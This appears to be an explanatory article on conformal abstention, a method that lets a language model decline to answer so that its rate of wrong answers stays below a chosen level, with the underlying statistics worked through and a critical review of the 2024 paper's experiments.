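# Conformal abstention: bounding how often a language model answers wrongly

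## Before 2024: abstention, self-consistency and conformal risk control

Conformal abstention makes a large language model say "I don't know" when it has too little confidence in its answer. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, built the method from existing parts. They measured confidence by sampling several answers to the same question and checking whether they agreed, then used conformal risk control, a theorem from statistics, to set a confidence cut-off from a set of labelled questions. The cut-off guarantees that, on average, the share of questions the model answers wrongly stays at or below a level the user picks.

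A model that answers every question will assert some falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations when they look plausible. Letting the model decline to answer can reduce these errors, but it leaves more questions unanswered. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* that any system can reach an error rate of zero by never answering, so an error count means little without a count of refusals.

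Suppose a model gets 100 questions, answers 60 and declines 40, and 9 of its 60 answers are wrong. Its *abstention rate*, the share of all questions it declines, is 40%. Its *hallucination risk*, the probability that it answers a question and the answer is wrong, is 9%, because declined questions count in the total. Its *error rate among answers*, the share of its answers that are wrong, is 15%. This equals the hallucination risk divided by one minus the abstention rate (0.09/0.6). If the model had answered only 15 questions and still got 9 wrong, its hallucination risk would still be 9%, but its error rate among answers would be 60%. Conformal abstention bounds the hallucination risk, which Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) carefully distinguish from the error rate among released answers in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*.

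Guessing has persisted as models have improved. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. This figure is a third kind of rate. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson, Keating and colleagues, who designed the test at Artificial Analysis, divide the number of wrong answers by the number of questions that did not get a correct answer, including refusals and partly correct answers. In the 100-question example, the rate is 9/49, or about 18%. The 59% is therefore a share of the questions Astra did not get right, not of all the answers it gave. It is still high for a test whose prompt, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, tells the model to answer only if it is confident. Models also differ a lot, and Artificial Analysis'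 *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4%.

Part of the explanation lies in how people score models. If a correct answer earns a point and a wrong one scores no lower than a refusal, a model does best by always guessing. Terven and colleagues remove this incentive with a rule that sets a threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns $1-\tau$, a wrong one loses $\tau$ and a refusal earns nothing. A model whose answer is correct with probability $p$ then expects to score $p-\tau$ by answering, so it should answer exactly when $p>\tau$. At $\tau=0.85$, for example, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. In practice $p$ is unknown, and a language model provides only a score that, at best, rises and falls with $p$.

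### Log-probability and agreement

By 2023 researchers had two main candidates for such a score. The more direct one uses the probabilities from which the model generates its text. At every step the model assigns a probability to each token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. Multiplying these along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

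$$\log p(s\mid x)=\sum_i \log p(s_i\mid s_{<i},x),$$

where $x$ is the question, $s_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer $s$, and $s_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. This log-probability score comes almost for free, and for a one-word answer it is a sensible thing to look at.

Summing token log-probabilities penalizes long answers, because no term is positive and each extra token can only lower the total or leave it unchanged. If every token has probability 0.9, a five-token answer has probability 0.59 and a fifty-token answer has probability 0.005. The usual fix is to divide the sum by the number of tokens. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) interpret this as assuming that long answers are, on average, no more uncertain than short ones. That is sometimes roughly true, but on trivia questions, where the reference answer is usually a few words, a long answer may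 well indicate more uncertainty, and dividing by length discards that information.

Dividing by length also doesn't account for different wordings of the same answer. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The model seems uncertain if each string counts as a separate answer, but the first two mean the same thing and together have probability 0.9.

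The alternative is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the generation, and see whether the answers agree. This goes back to *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), which used agreement to improve accuracy, not to decide when to abstain. Wang and colleagues had a model reason through each problem 40 times and took the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, however different, tend to reach the same answer, while incorrect ones tend to reach different answers. They also found that the model gave its attempts nearly equal probabilities after correction for length, so weighting the votes by probability gained nothing over a plain count (74.1% against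 74.4%). Agreement was a much better guide than probability to which attempts were right.

Disagreement among sampled answers can also serve as a warning that the model may be wrong. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) applied this idea to longer passages. When a model has learned a fact, its samples tend to repeat it, and when it is making something up, they tend to diverge and contradict one another. Kuhn and colleagues grouped sampled answers by meaning, treating two answers as the same if each implies the other in the context of the question, and measured how widely the probability was spread over the groups. Cole and colleagues used the simplest version, which was to take the model's answer at temperature zero (the setting with no randomness), draw 10 more answers with some randomness, and count how many matched the original word for word, ignoring case and punctuation.

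On short answers, agreement is little better than likelihood for choosing which questions to answer. Cole and colleagues measured what share of TriviaQA, a standard set of trivia questions, PaLM could answer while staying at 80% accuracy, and got 88.1% with agreement and 87.6% with likelihood. On unambiguous questions from another dataset, Natural Questions, likelihood was slightly better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Agreement had a clear advantage when they read the score as a probability. On TriviaQA its average gap from the true accuracy was 0.052, against 0.205 for likelihood. It also held up better on ambiguous questions. The case against likelihood is mainly about long answers, but checking for exact agreement is of little use there either, since two long answers almost never match word for word.

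Agreement between samples also misses some errors, as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge. If a model has learned something false from its training data, it will repeat the same wrong answer in nearly every sample, and further sampling won't reveal this *confident error*.

### Where to put the cut-off

Given a score, the obvious abstention rule is to answer if the score reaches a threshold $\lambda$ and otherwise decline. Choosing $\lambda$ is harder, and most earlier work on language models made little attempt to do it. Researchers ranked a test set by confidence and reported how good the ranking was. For example, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained a separate predictor of a question-answering model's errors and found that it let the model answer 56% of questions at 80% accuracy, compared with 48% using the model's own probabilities.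 This is a fair way to compare two scores, but finding the threshold that gives 80% accuracy requires the correct answers to the test questions, which nobody has when real users are asking.

The natural workaround is to find the threshold on some labelled questions and then reuse it on new ones. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues read the earlier papers as implicitly suggesting this, and note that it has no guarantee. It has none because the procedure picks the most permissive threshold that looks acceptable on one sample, and some thresholds look acceptable by luck.

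Guarantees on the error rate among answers came earlier in image classification. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) searched over thresholds, computed a statistical upper bound on that error rate at each one, and corrected for the number they tried. On the ImageNet photo collection, they could guarantee with 99.9% probability that the true label would be missing from the network's top five guesses for at most 2% of the images it classified, while it still classified almost 60% of all images. *Learn then Test* (2021) later gave a guarantee on the same quantity within a more general framework. Neither method is specific to images, but the language-model papers on abstention had not adopted this kind of guarantee.

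### Calibration sets, exchangeability and conformal prediction

Conformal methods start from a *calibration set*: $n$ labelled questions that played no part in training the model. They need one assumption about these questions, which is that the calibration questions and the new question are *exchangeable*. Formally, the joint probability of the $n+1$ cases is the same in whatever order one lists them. Independent draws from a single source satisfy this. So do cards dealt from a shuffled deck, which are not independent, so the assumption is a little weaker than the usual one. What it buys is that the new question is not special: given the $n+1$ cases as an unordered pile, each is equally likely to be the new one. (A calibration set of film trivia and a new question about drug doses would break the assumption.)

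*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s, uses this fact to produce sets of candidate answers that contain the true one with a chosen probability. Suppose we have a score for how badly an answer fits its question, and we compute it for the true answers to 99 calibration questions. For a new question, we return every candidate whose score is no greater than the 90th smallest of those 99. By exchangeability, the score of the new question's true answer is equally likely to take any rank among all 100 true-answer scores, so with probability at least 90% it is among the lowest 90 and the true answer is in the set. This holds however good or bad the model is, though a bad model produces large sets.

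A language model's candidate answers cannot all be checked, because any text is a candidate. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a procedure that samples answers one at a time, discards those that have low estimated quality or are too similar to one already kept, and stops once a confidence score for the whole set is high enough. The three thresholds are calibrated so that, with high probability, the set contains at least one acceptable answer. In one application, the answers are radiology reports generated from X-rays. The guarantee applies to open-ended text, but only to the set as a whole. The other answers in the set may be wrong, and the procedure does not decide whether a single answer is good enough to show or whether to say nothing.

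### The conformal risk control theorem

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended conformal prediction to losses other than "the true answer is missing from the set", which was necessary for abstention.

Write $L_i(\lambda)$ for the loss on question $i$ at threshold $\lambda$. In the case of abstention, the loss is 1 if the model answers and is wrong, and 0 otherwise, so the expected loss is exactly the hallucination risk. Let $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ be the average loss over the $n$ calibration questions, and let $\alpha$ be the *target risk*, the level below which the user wants to stay. The rule is to choose $\hat\lambda$, the smallest $\lambda$ for which

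$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R_n(\lambda)+\frac{1}{n+1}\;\le\;\alpha .$$

If no $\lambda$ qualifies, the rule falls back on the largest one, $\lambda_{\max}$, at which the system declines everything. The theorem says that the expected loss on a new question is then at most $\alpha$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)\big]\le\alpha .$$

Multiplied through by $n+1$, the rule is that the number of wrong answers on the calibration set, plus one, must not exceed $\alpha(n+1)$. With 100 calibration questions and a target of 10%, the threshold must be high enough that the model gives at most 9 wrong answers, whereas the naive rule would allow 10. With 8 questions, $\alpha(n+1)$ is only 0.9, so the rule can't be met even with no wrong answers, and the system never answers.

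The proof is short, and each assumption does one identifiable job in it.

Start by imagining that the new question's label were available too. One could then add the new case to the calibration set and choose $\lambda'$, the smallest threshold at which the average loss over all $n+1$ cases is at most $\alpha$. Such a threshold exists because of an assumption that no loss exceeds $\alpha$ at $\lambda_{\max}$. For abstention this is trivial, since a system that declines everything has zero loss. (There is also a technical condition, that the losses are right-continuous in $\lambda$. It ensures that $\lambda'$ itself meets the target, and not merely the thresholds just above it. With a finite list of candidate thresholds the issue does not arise.)

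The new case's label is not available, so we assume its loss is the largest possible, 1. The average loss over all $n+1$ cases is therefore at most $\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R_n(\lambda)+\frac{1}{n+1}$, which is why the actual rule includes the extra $\frac{1}{n+1}$. Any threshold that passes the actual rule would also have passed the imaginary one, so $\hat\lambda$ can't be smaller than $\lambda'$. If no threshold passes the actual rule, $\hat\lambda$ is $\lambda_{\max}$, which can't be smaller than $\lambda'$ either.

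The threshold $\lambda'$ depends only on the pile of $n+1$ cases, not on which of them is new. Because the cases are exchangeable, the new case is equally likely to be any member of a given pile. Its expected loss at $\lambda'$, given the pile, is therefore the average loss over the pile, which $\lambda'$ was chosen to keep at or below $\alpha$. This step would fail for $\hat\lambda$, which depends on which case is new.

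The last step of the proof goes from $\lambda'$ back to $\hat\lambda$ and requires *monotonicity*, meaning that the loss never rises as the threshold rises. Since $\hat\lambda\ge\lambda'$, the loss on the new case is no greater at $\hat\lambda$ than at $\lambda'$. The expected loss at $\lambda'$ is at most $\alpha$, so the expected loss at $\hat\lambda$ is too. Hallucination risk is monotone because raising the threshold can only turn answers into refusals, but the error rate among answers can rise with the threshold if correct answers are removed and wrong ones remain.

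The expectation in the theorem is over the draw of the calibration set as well as the new question, so the guarantee covers the procedure's average loss, not the loss at the particular threshold someone ends up with. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a threshold for marking polyps in medical images, using 1,000 calibration images and aiming to miss at most 10% of the polyp pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the mean share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so individual splits will have fallen on both sides of the target. They also proved that the expected loss is at least $\alpha-\frac{2}{n+1}$ for independent draws and a loss between 0 and 1 that has no fixed jump points, which means the rule is only slightly stricter than necessary. None of the four tasks they tested involved declining to answer.

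## April 2024: how conformal abstention scores an answer and sets its threshold

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues at Google DeepMind first posted conformal abstention online in April 2024. They then presented it at a workshop on the statistics of language models at NeurIPS 2024, a major machine-learning conference.

### Scoring an answer

The system first takes the model's temperature-zero answer, which the user sees if the system answers. It then samples ten more answers at temperature 0.9 and asks the same model whether each agrees with the first. The *match count* is the number that agree, from 0 to 10. If it is below the threshold $\lambda$, the system says "I don't know".

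Cole and colleagues had already counted how many answers matched the temperature-zero answer word for word. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues instead had the model, Google's Gemini Pro, judge whether answers agree. The prompt contains the question and two answers and asks the model to rate the answers' similarity from 0 to 10. The pair counts as a match if the rating is above a preset cut-off. One test puzzle asks when Jennifer could have gone to the library, and the reference answer is "1pm to 4pm". Gemini Pro answered correctly, in nine sentences that go through most of her day. A reader who knows the question can tell whether another answer like this gives the same hours.

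Judging the ten samples one at a time takes ten calls to the model, on top of the eleven answers it has to generate. The *expected match count* needs only one. A single prompt lists all ten samples and asks how many mean the same as the main answer, adding that generic answers do not count. The system ignores the number the model would write and averages over all the numbers it might have written:

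$$g(X)=\sum_{i} i\,q(i\mid X),$$

where $q(i\mid X)$ is the probability the model gives to the reply "$i$" for question $X$. If it puts probability 0.5 on "8", 0.3 on "9" and 0.2 on "10", the score is 8.7. Fractional scores separate questions that a plain count would leave tied. The drawback is that the system needs the model's token probabilities, so this score is unavailable for a model that returns only text.

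Both scores simplify the full method, which gives the temperature-zero answer no special status. In the full method, the model compares every answer with every other, and the system puts forward the one with the most matches, much as majority voting would. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. Eleven answers require 55 comparisons if the order within a pair makes no difference. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues describe this version but ran their tests with the two scores that need fewer comparisons.

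| Score | Answers to generate | Calls to judge agreement | Needs token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Match count | 11 | 10 | No |
| Expected match count | 11 | 1 | Yes |
| Match count over all pairs | 11 | 55 | No |

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues argue that the extra answers add no overhead, since many applications already sample several answers and pick one. That is fair for those applications, but in others the system now generates eleven answers instead of one.

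### From scores to a threshold

Write $f(X)$ for the model's answer to question $X$, $g(X)$ for its score and $Y$ for the reference answer. The *match function* $m$ is an automatic test that equals 1 if $f(X)$ agrees with $Y$ and 0 if it doesn't. Let $a_\lambda(X)$ be 1 if the system abstains, meaning $g(X)<\lambda$, and 0 otherwise. The loss is

$$\ell(X,Y;\lambda)=\big(1-a_\lambda(X)\big)\big(1-m(X;f(X),Y)\big),$$

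which is 1 if the system answers wrongly and 0 in every other case.

Raising the threshold $\lambda$ can only change the first factor from 1 to 0, and the second factor doesn't depend on $\lambda$. The loss therefore never increases with $\lambda$, as the conformal risk control theorem requires. The abstention rate never decreases with $\lambda$, so the rule uses the smallest threshold that qualifies.

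With $n=100$ and $\alpha=0.10$, as in the earlier example, the rule allows nine wrong answers on the calibration set. Suppose five of the model's wrong answers have a match count of 10, three have 9, three have 8, and the rest score lower. A threshold of 10 lets through five errors, a threshold of 9 lets through eight, and a threshold of 8 lets through 11. The rule therefore sets $\lambda=9$.

Correct answers don't affect the threshold, but they determine how often the system abstains. Say the model gets 80 of the 100 calibration questions right. If 70 of those 80 answers score 9 or more, the system answers 78 questions and declines 22. If only 20 do, the threshold is the same but the system declines 72. A better scoring method therefore reduces refusals without changing the guarantee.

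Ties can also make the system decline more questions than it needs to. The rule would have tolerated a ninth error, but the three wrong answers with a match count of 8 are tied, so a threshold must let through all of them or none. Expected match counts would probably separate them, and the threshold could then fall far enough to let one through, along with any correct answers that score higher. Ties at the top score can make the system decline everything. If ten wrong answers had a match count of 10, even the strictest useful threshold would let through too many errors.

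The example also shows why the theorem of Angelopoulos and colleagues needs its continuity condition and why the candidate thresholds should be a fixed list, such as the whole numbers. If $\lambda$ could take any value, thresholds just above 8 would be acceptable because they let through 8 errors, but the lower limit of the acceptable thresholds would be 8 itself, which lets through 11 errors.

The rule also implies a minimum size for the calibration set. Even with no errors at all, it requires $\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha$, or

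$$n\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\alpha}-1 .$$

The minimum is therefore 9 calibration questions for a 10% target, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%. In the tests with a 5% target, the system declined every question when it had 10 or 15 calibration questions and began to answer at 20. Even with 19 questions, the rule allows no errors at a 5% target, so the threshold must exceed the score of every wrong answer in the set, and a single wrong answer with a match count of 10 makes the system decline every question. The rule allows one error only when the set has at least 39 questions.

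### How far one threshold can miss

The guarantee is an average over calibration sets, and most users will calibrate once. How far off could their threshold be?

This is easy to work out if the calibration questions are independent draws and the scores have no ties. Take $n=100$ and $\alpha=0.10$ again, and let $\lambda^*$ be the threshold at which the true risk is exactly 10%. The rule ends up below $\lambda^*$, and so above the target risk, whenever 9 or fewer of the calibration questions are errors that score at least $\lambda^*$. Each question has a 10% chance of being such an error, so their number follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of 9 or fewer is 45%. The same calculation for a risk of 15% gives 5.5%. Someone who calibrates once therefore has nearly even odds of exceeding the target, but is unlikely to exceed it by more than half. (Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give a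 looser bound for thresholds from conformal risk control. In this case it comes to a risk of at most 21%, with 95% probability.)

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) describes the same behaviour in ordinary conformal prediction, where the probability that a new prediction set contains the true answer varies between calibration sets according to a Beta distribution. The standard guarantee controls only the mean of that distribution. The lower tail gives the frequency of calibration sets for which this probability is unusually low.

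*Upper-bound calibration* guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over calibration sets, that the true risk at the chosen threshold is at most $\alpha$. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) uses the calibration data to compute an upper bound on the true risk at each threshold $\lambda$. Each bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The method then chooses the smallest $\lambda$ for which the bound is below $\alpha$ at that threshold and at all higher ones.

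Because the risk is monotone in the threshold, searching over many thresholds requires no correction, as it did for Geifman and El-Yaniv. The procedure can exceed the target risk $\alpha$ only by choosing a threshold below $\lambda^*$, and it can do so only if the upper bound at $\lambda^*$ is below $\alpha$, although the true risk there equals $\alpha$. The bound fails in this way at a single fixed threshold with probability at most $\delta$. The proof assumes independent draws, not just exchangeability.

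The margin added to the observed risk $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ depends on the bound. The simplest bound, from Hoeffding's inequality, adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. With 100 questions and $\delta=0.05$, this is 12 percentage points, which exceeds the 10% target, so the system would never answer. Conformal risk control adds only $(1-\alpha)/n$, or 0.9 points in the same example.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore used tighter bounds, two of which suit a loss that is always 0 or 1. Both use the relative entropy

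$$\mathrm{kl}(p,q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

which is zero when $p=q$ and grows as the two move apart. The *Bernoulli relative-entropy bound* is the largest true risk that is still close enough to the observed one:

$$\hat R_{\mathrm{kl}}(\lambda)=\sup\Big\{p:\ \mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R_n(\lambda),p\big)\le\frac{\ln(\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}\Big\}.$$

The *Hoeffding-Bentkus bound* is the largest true risk at which so few errors would not be too surprising:

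$$\hat R_{\mathrm{HB}}(\lambda)=\sup\Big\{p:\ \min\Big(e^{-n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R_n(\lambda),p)},\ \Pr\big[\mathrm{Bin}(n,p)\le n\hat R_n(\lambda)\big]\Big)\ge\delta\Big\},$$

where $\mathrm{Bin}(n,p)$ is the number of errors in $n$ independent questions that each go wrong with probability $p$. Bates and colleagues multiply the binomial probability by $e\approx2.72$ to cover losses anywhere between 0 and 1, but they also show that a 0/1 loss doesn't need the factor, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues omit it. For a 0/1 loss, the binomial probability is exact and the exponential term never improves on it, so in practice this is just the binomial calculation from above, run in reverse.

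With 100 calibration questions, a 10% target and $\delta=0.05$, conformal risk control allows 9 errors, the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound 4 and the relative-entropy bound 1. For the system to answer at all, they need at least 9, 29 and 47 calibration questions respectively. In the worked example, 5 wrong answers have a match count of 10, so either upper bound would make the system decline every question, whereas conformal risk control sets a threshold of 9. The difference matters much less with more data. With 3,200 questions, conformal risk control allows 319 errors and the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound about 290.

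Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also propose a data-splitting variant, which runs conformal risk control on separate parts of the calibration set and keeps the highest resulting threshold. Its risk is at most $e\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, a looser bound than $\alpha$.

Upper bounds had another advantage in 2024. They can handle losses that sometimes rise with the threshold, if one divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds, whereas Angelopoulos and colleagues had shown that conformal risk control can miss its target by an arbitrary amount on such losses. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) has since narrowed the gap between the two methods by separating the proof for conformal risk control into two steps. The first shows that monotonicity makes the threshold rule stable, which roughly means that leaving out one case does not push the threshold in a harmful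 direction. The second shows that stability gives the guarantee, so a loss that isn't monotone can still have the guarantee if its threshold rule is stable for another reason.

### Deciding what counts as correct

The method described so far uses the match function to determine which answers are wrong. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues build this function from a similarity score between the model's answer and the reference answer, and count the two as matching if the score is at least $\beta$. Similarity can be defined broadly enough that, if the request is to name a European capital, "London" matches a reference answer of "Paris".

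For the short answers in TriviaQA they used *recall*, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer, with $\beta=0.5$. The more common F1 score also depends on the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, so it penalizes a correct answer for being long. The nine sentences about Jennifer contain every word of "1pm to 4pm", so their recall is 1, but their F1 score is close to zero. However, recall can also give a wrong answer a high score, since an answer that mentions all the hours of Jennifer's day contains those words even if its conclusion is wrong.

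To see how much this matters, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 pairs of answers by hand for each dataset. Recall made no mistakes on TriviaQA. On Temporal Sequences, the set of puzzles that includes Jennifer's, recall made 13 mistakes and F1 made 45. For those puzzles they had Gemini Pro rate the similarity instead, which led to 4 mistakes with $\beta=7$ on a ten-point scale.

They then turned these counts into a guarantee. A truly wrong answer either fails the match test, in which case it appears among the measured errors, or passes it, in which case it is a *false match*. Hence

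$$\text{true errors}\ \le\ \text{measured errors}+\text{false matches}.$$

The total number of mistakes by the match function can go up or down as $\beta$ rises, since a stricter test also rejects more correct answers. The number of false matches can only go down, so conformal risk control applies again, this time to $\beta$. The rule is to take the smallest $\beta$ for which

$$\frac{\text{false matches among the hand-checked pairs}+1}{n+1}\ \le\ \alpha_m,$$

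where $n$ is now the number of hand-checked pairs and $\alpha_m$ is the tolerated rate of false matches. (The formula printed in the paper sums $1-m$, which counts all rejected pairs, but the argument needs the false matches.) Even if all 4 mistakes on Temporal Sequences were false matches, the left-hand side is $(4+1)/101$, or about 5%. The true error rate is therefore at most about 5 percentage points above the measured one, in expectation. For TriviaQA, with no mistakes, the slack is $1/101$, or about 1 point.

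A five-point gap is large when the target risk is 5%. A system that meets this target according to the match function is guaranteed only to have a true hallucination risk of at most about 10%. This is a worst case, and the actual gap may well be smaller, but guaranteeing a smaller gap would require more hand-checking or a better match function. On Temporal Sequences, Gemini Pro writes the answers and judges both whether they agree with one another and whether they are correct, so the 100 hand-checked pairs are the only outside check on its judgement.

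Two months after conformal abstention appeared, Overman, Vallon and Bayati (2024), in *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control*, proposed setting both thresholds together on a single calibration set. They mainly study how to make an existing model's predictions respect a known property, such as that predicted survival should fall with cancer stage. For this they use a version of conformal risk control with several thresholds. In an appendix they apply it to abstention, with a threshold $\lambda_a$ for abstaining and a match test that accepts any similarity of at least $1-\lambda_m$. Raising $\lambda_a$ or $\lambda_m$ never increases the loss. Among the pairs that meet the target, they pick the one that minimizes $c_1\lambda_a+c_2\lambda_m$, with weights chosen by the user.

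This requires one fewer calibration set, but it changes what the guarantee means. Raising $\lambda_m$ loosens the match test, so the procedure can reach its target by accepting more wrong answers as correct. If similarity runs from 0 to 1, then at $\lambda_m=1$ every answer passes and the loss is zero even if the model never refuses. Only the weights counteract this, and the user can't set them from the calibration data, because Overman and colleagues use question-answer pairs with no human judgement of which answers match. The separate hand-checked set takes some labour, but it ties the measured error rate to the true one.

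## The 2024 tests on TriviaQA and Temporal Sequences, and later comparisons of scores

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested conformal abstention on a 2023 version of Gemini Pro, using 4,000 Temporal Sequences puzzles and 1,000 TriviaQA questions. They held out 20% of each dataset for testing (800 puzzles and 200 trivia questions) and drew calibration sets of different sizes from the rest, starting at 10 questions. For each size, they drew ten sets and averaged the results.

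Of the two datasets, only TriviaQA tests what the model remembers, which is what most people have in mind when they worry about hallucination. A Temporal Sequences puzzle describes where someone was during a day and asks when they could have gone somewhere else. The question contains every fact the model needs, so a wrong answer is a mistake in reading or reasoning.

### Agreement against log-probability

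The table gives the results for conformal risk control with the largest calibration sets. Each cell shows the hallucination risk, then the abstention rate.

| Dataset | Target risk | Expected match count | Match count | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences | 5% | 3.5% / 33% | 1.5% / 41% | 3.8% / 61% |
| Temporal Sequences | 10% | 8.2% / 12% | 6.5% / 11% | 8.4% / 22% |
| TriviaQA | 10% | 7.1% / 65% | 0% / 100% | 6.2% / 54% |
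| TriviaQA | 20% | 14.2% / 12% | 13.4% / 14% | 14.3% / 37% |

All twelve averages meet their targets, but most are well below them, which is a little odd. For a score with few ties and a calibration set of this size, the lower bound proved by Angelopoulos and colleagues implies that the average risk is no more than a fraction of a point below the target, yet the average for log-probability is 14.3% against a target of 20%. A coarse list of candidate thresholds would produce such a gap, as would a test set that happened to be easier than the calibration questions. With 200 test questions, chance alone moves a measured risk of 20% by almost 3 points either way.

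Since every score meets the target, the better score is the one that makes the system decline less often. On Temporal Sequences, agreement is clearly better than log-probability. At the 5% target, the system answers 67% of the puzzles with the expected match count and 39% with log-probability. At the 10% target, it answers 88% and 78%. Log-probability would be expected to do badly here because Gemini Pro's answers to these puzzles are long.

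The plain match count does about as well as the expected match count at a risk limit of 10%, but at 5% it declines to answer more often and its risk is only 1.5%. This is probably because many questions have tied scores. The count has only eleven possible values, and moving the threshold one step apparently cuts the risk from above 5% to 1.5%.

For TriviaQA the abstract claims "comparable performance" with log-probability, which is hard to square with the table. At the 10% target, log-probability lets the system answer 46% of the questions, the expected match count 35%, and the match count none. At 20% the order reverses, and the agreement scores let it answer 88% and 86% against 63% for log-probability. These are two large differences in opposite directions, and anyone choosing a score would want to know about both. (The 11-point gap at the stricter target amounts to about 22 test questions,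 so some of it could be luck. The 25-point gap at the looser target is much harder to explain that way.)

### Why the match count declined everything

The other tables for the match count suggest an explanation for the 100%. The strictest threshold that still allows any answers requires all ten samples to agree with the main answer. At that threshold, the system appears to have answered about 81% of the questions and given wrong answers to about 12% of all questions. Only declining every question could bring the risk down to 10%, so the rule chose the threshold that does so.

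With the expected match count, the system did not decline every question, because the score's fractional values break the tie among unanimous answers. There is little sign, however, that they broke it usefully. When the target tightened from 20% to 10%, the system declined a further 53% of the questions and its risk fell by 7.1 points, so only about 13% of the additional refusals removed an error. Declining at random would have done about as well. With log-probability, the system declined a further 17% of the questions and its risk fell by 8.1 points, so nearly half of the additional refusals removed an error. On short factual answers, log-probability seems to contain some information about confident errors that agreement lacks, which would explain why it did better at the strict target and worse at the loose one.

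These numbers come from a 2023 model. *I-CALM* (2026), which tests prompts that reward abstention, reports that without such prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini got 14.5% of its TriviaQA answers wrong and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite got 7.8% wrong. The hallucination risk cannot exceed the error rate among answers, so Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite would meet a 10% target on questions like these without any abstention rule. Small open models are still far above 10%, with error rates of 59.3% for Qwen3-4B and 43.4% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

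### What calibration adds when labels are scarce

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also tested the naive rule, which leaves out the conformal correction. With a 5% target, 10 calibration questions and the expected match count, the naive rule's average risk was 7.9%, while under conformal risk control the model declined every question.

The theorem did prevent a violation, but by making the system abstain on every question. Its correction allows one fewer error on the calibration set. At a 5% target with 40 questions, the naive rule allows two errors and conformal risk control allows one, which can move the threshold considerably. With 3,200 questions, they allow 160 and 159, so the two rules are practically the same. The correction matters most with a few dozen to a few hundred labelled questions. Someone with only 10 needs more labels, while someone with thousands gets a proof from conformal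 risk control but almost no change in the system's behaviour.

### The upper-bound runs do not fit their formulas

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues report that upper-bound calibration performs much like conformal risk control. This would be surprising for small calibration sets, because the upper bounds add a much larger margin. The printed results also don't match the printed formulas.

Take the relative-entropy bound with 10 calibration questions and $\delta=0.05$. If the model makes no errors at all, $\mathrm{kl}(0,p)=-\ln(1-p)$, and the bound is

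$$\hat R_{\mathrm{kl}}=1-\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\ln(\sqrt{10}/0.05)}{10}\Big)\approx 0.34 .$$

More errors can only raise it. With a 10% target, the system should therefore decline every question, but the table shows almost no abstention.

A separate table lists values of the bound, but these equal the raw error rates. One value is 0.080, which is 2 errors in 25 questions. The formula gives about 0.34 for that case, so the margin that makes it an upper bound appears to be missing from the table.

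The Hoeffding-Bentkus rows have a similar problem. With 300 calibration questions and a 10% target, the bound as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues state it allows at most 21 errors, or 7%, and the stricter version with the factor of $e$ allows only 19. The average risk should therefore be no more than about 7% with either version, but the table has 11.4%, which is above the target. Test-set noise probably doesn't explain this, because even with only 200 test questions the standard error at a risk of 7% is 1.8 points.

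The simplest guess is that the code compared the raw error share with the target without adding the margin, so these runs would just repeat the naive rule. Whatever the cause, these rows can't support the claim that the two kinds of calibration perform alike. The rows for conformal risk control appear to pass the same check, since the system starts answering only once the calibration set reaches the minimum size.

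The paper's online record has only the original version, from April 2024. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues kept the abstract's claim about TriviaQA in the version for the NeurIPS workshop later that year. Neither version comes with a correction or with code that would show what the upper-bound runs did.

### Later work on confident errors

Conformal risk control works with any confidence score, so researchers can respond to the TriviaQA result by looking for a score that separates confident errors from correct answers. They usually compare scores by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, and a random score has 0.5.

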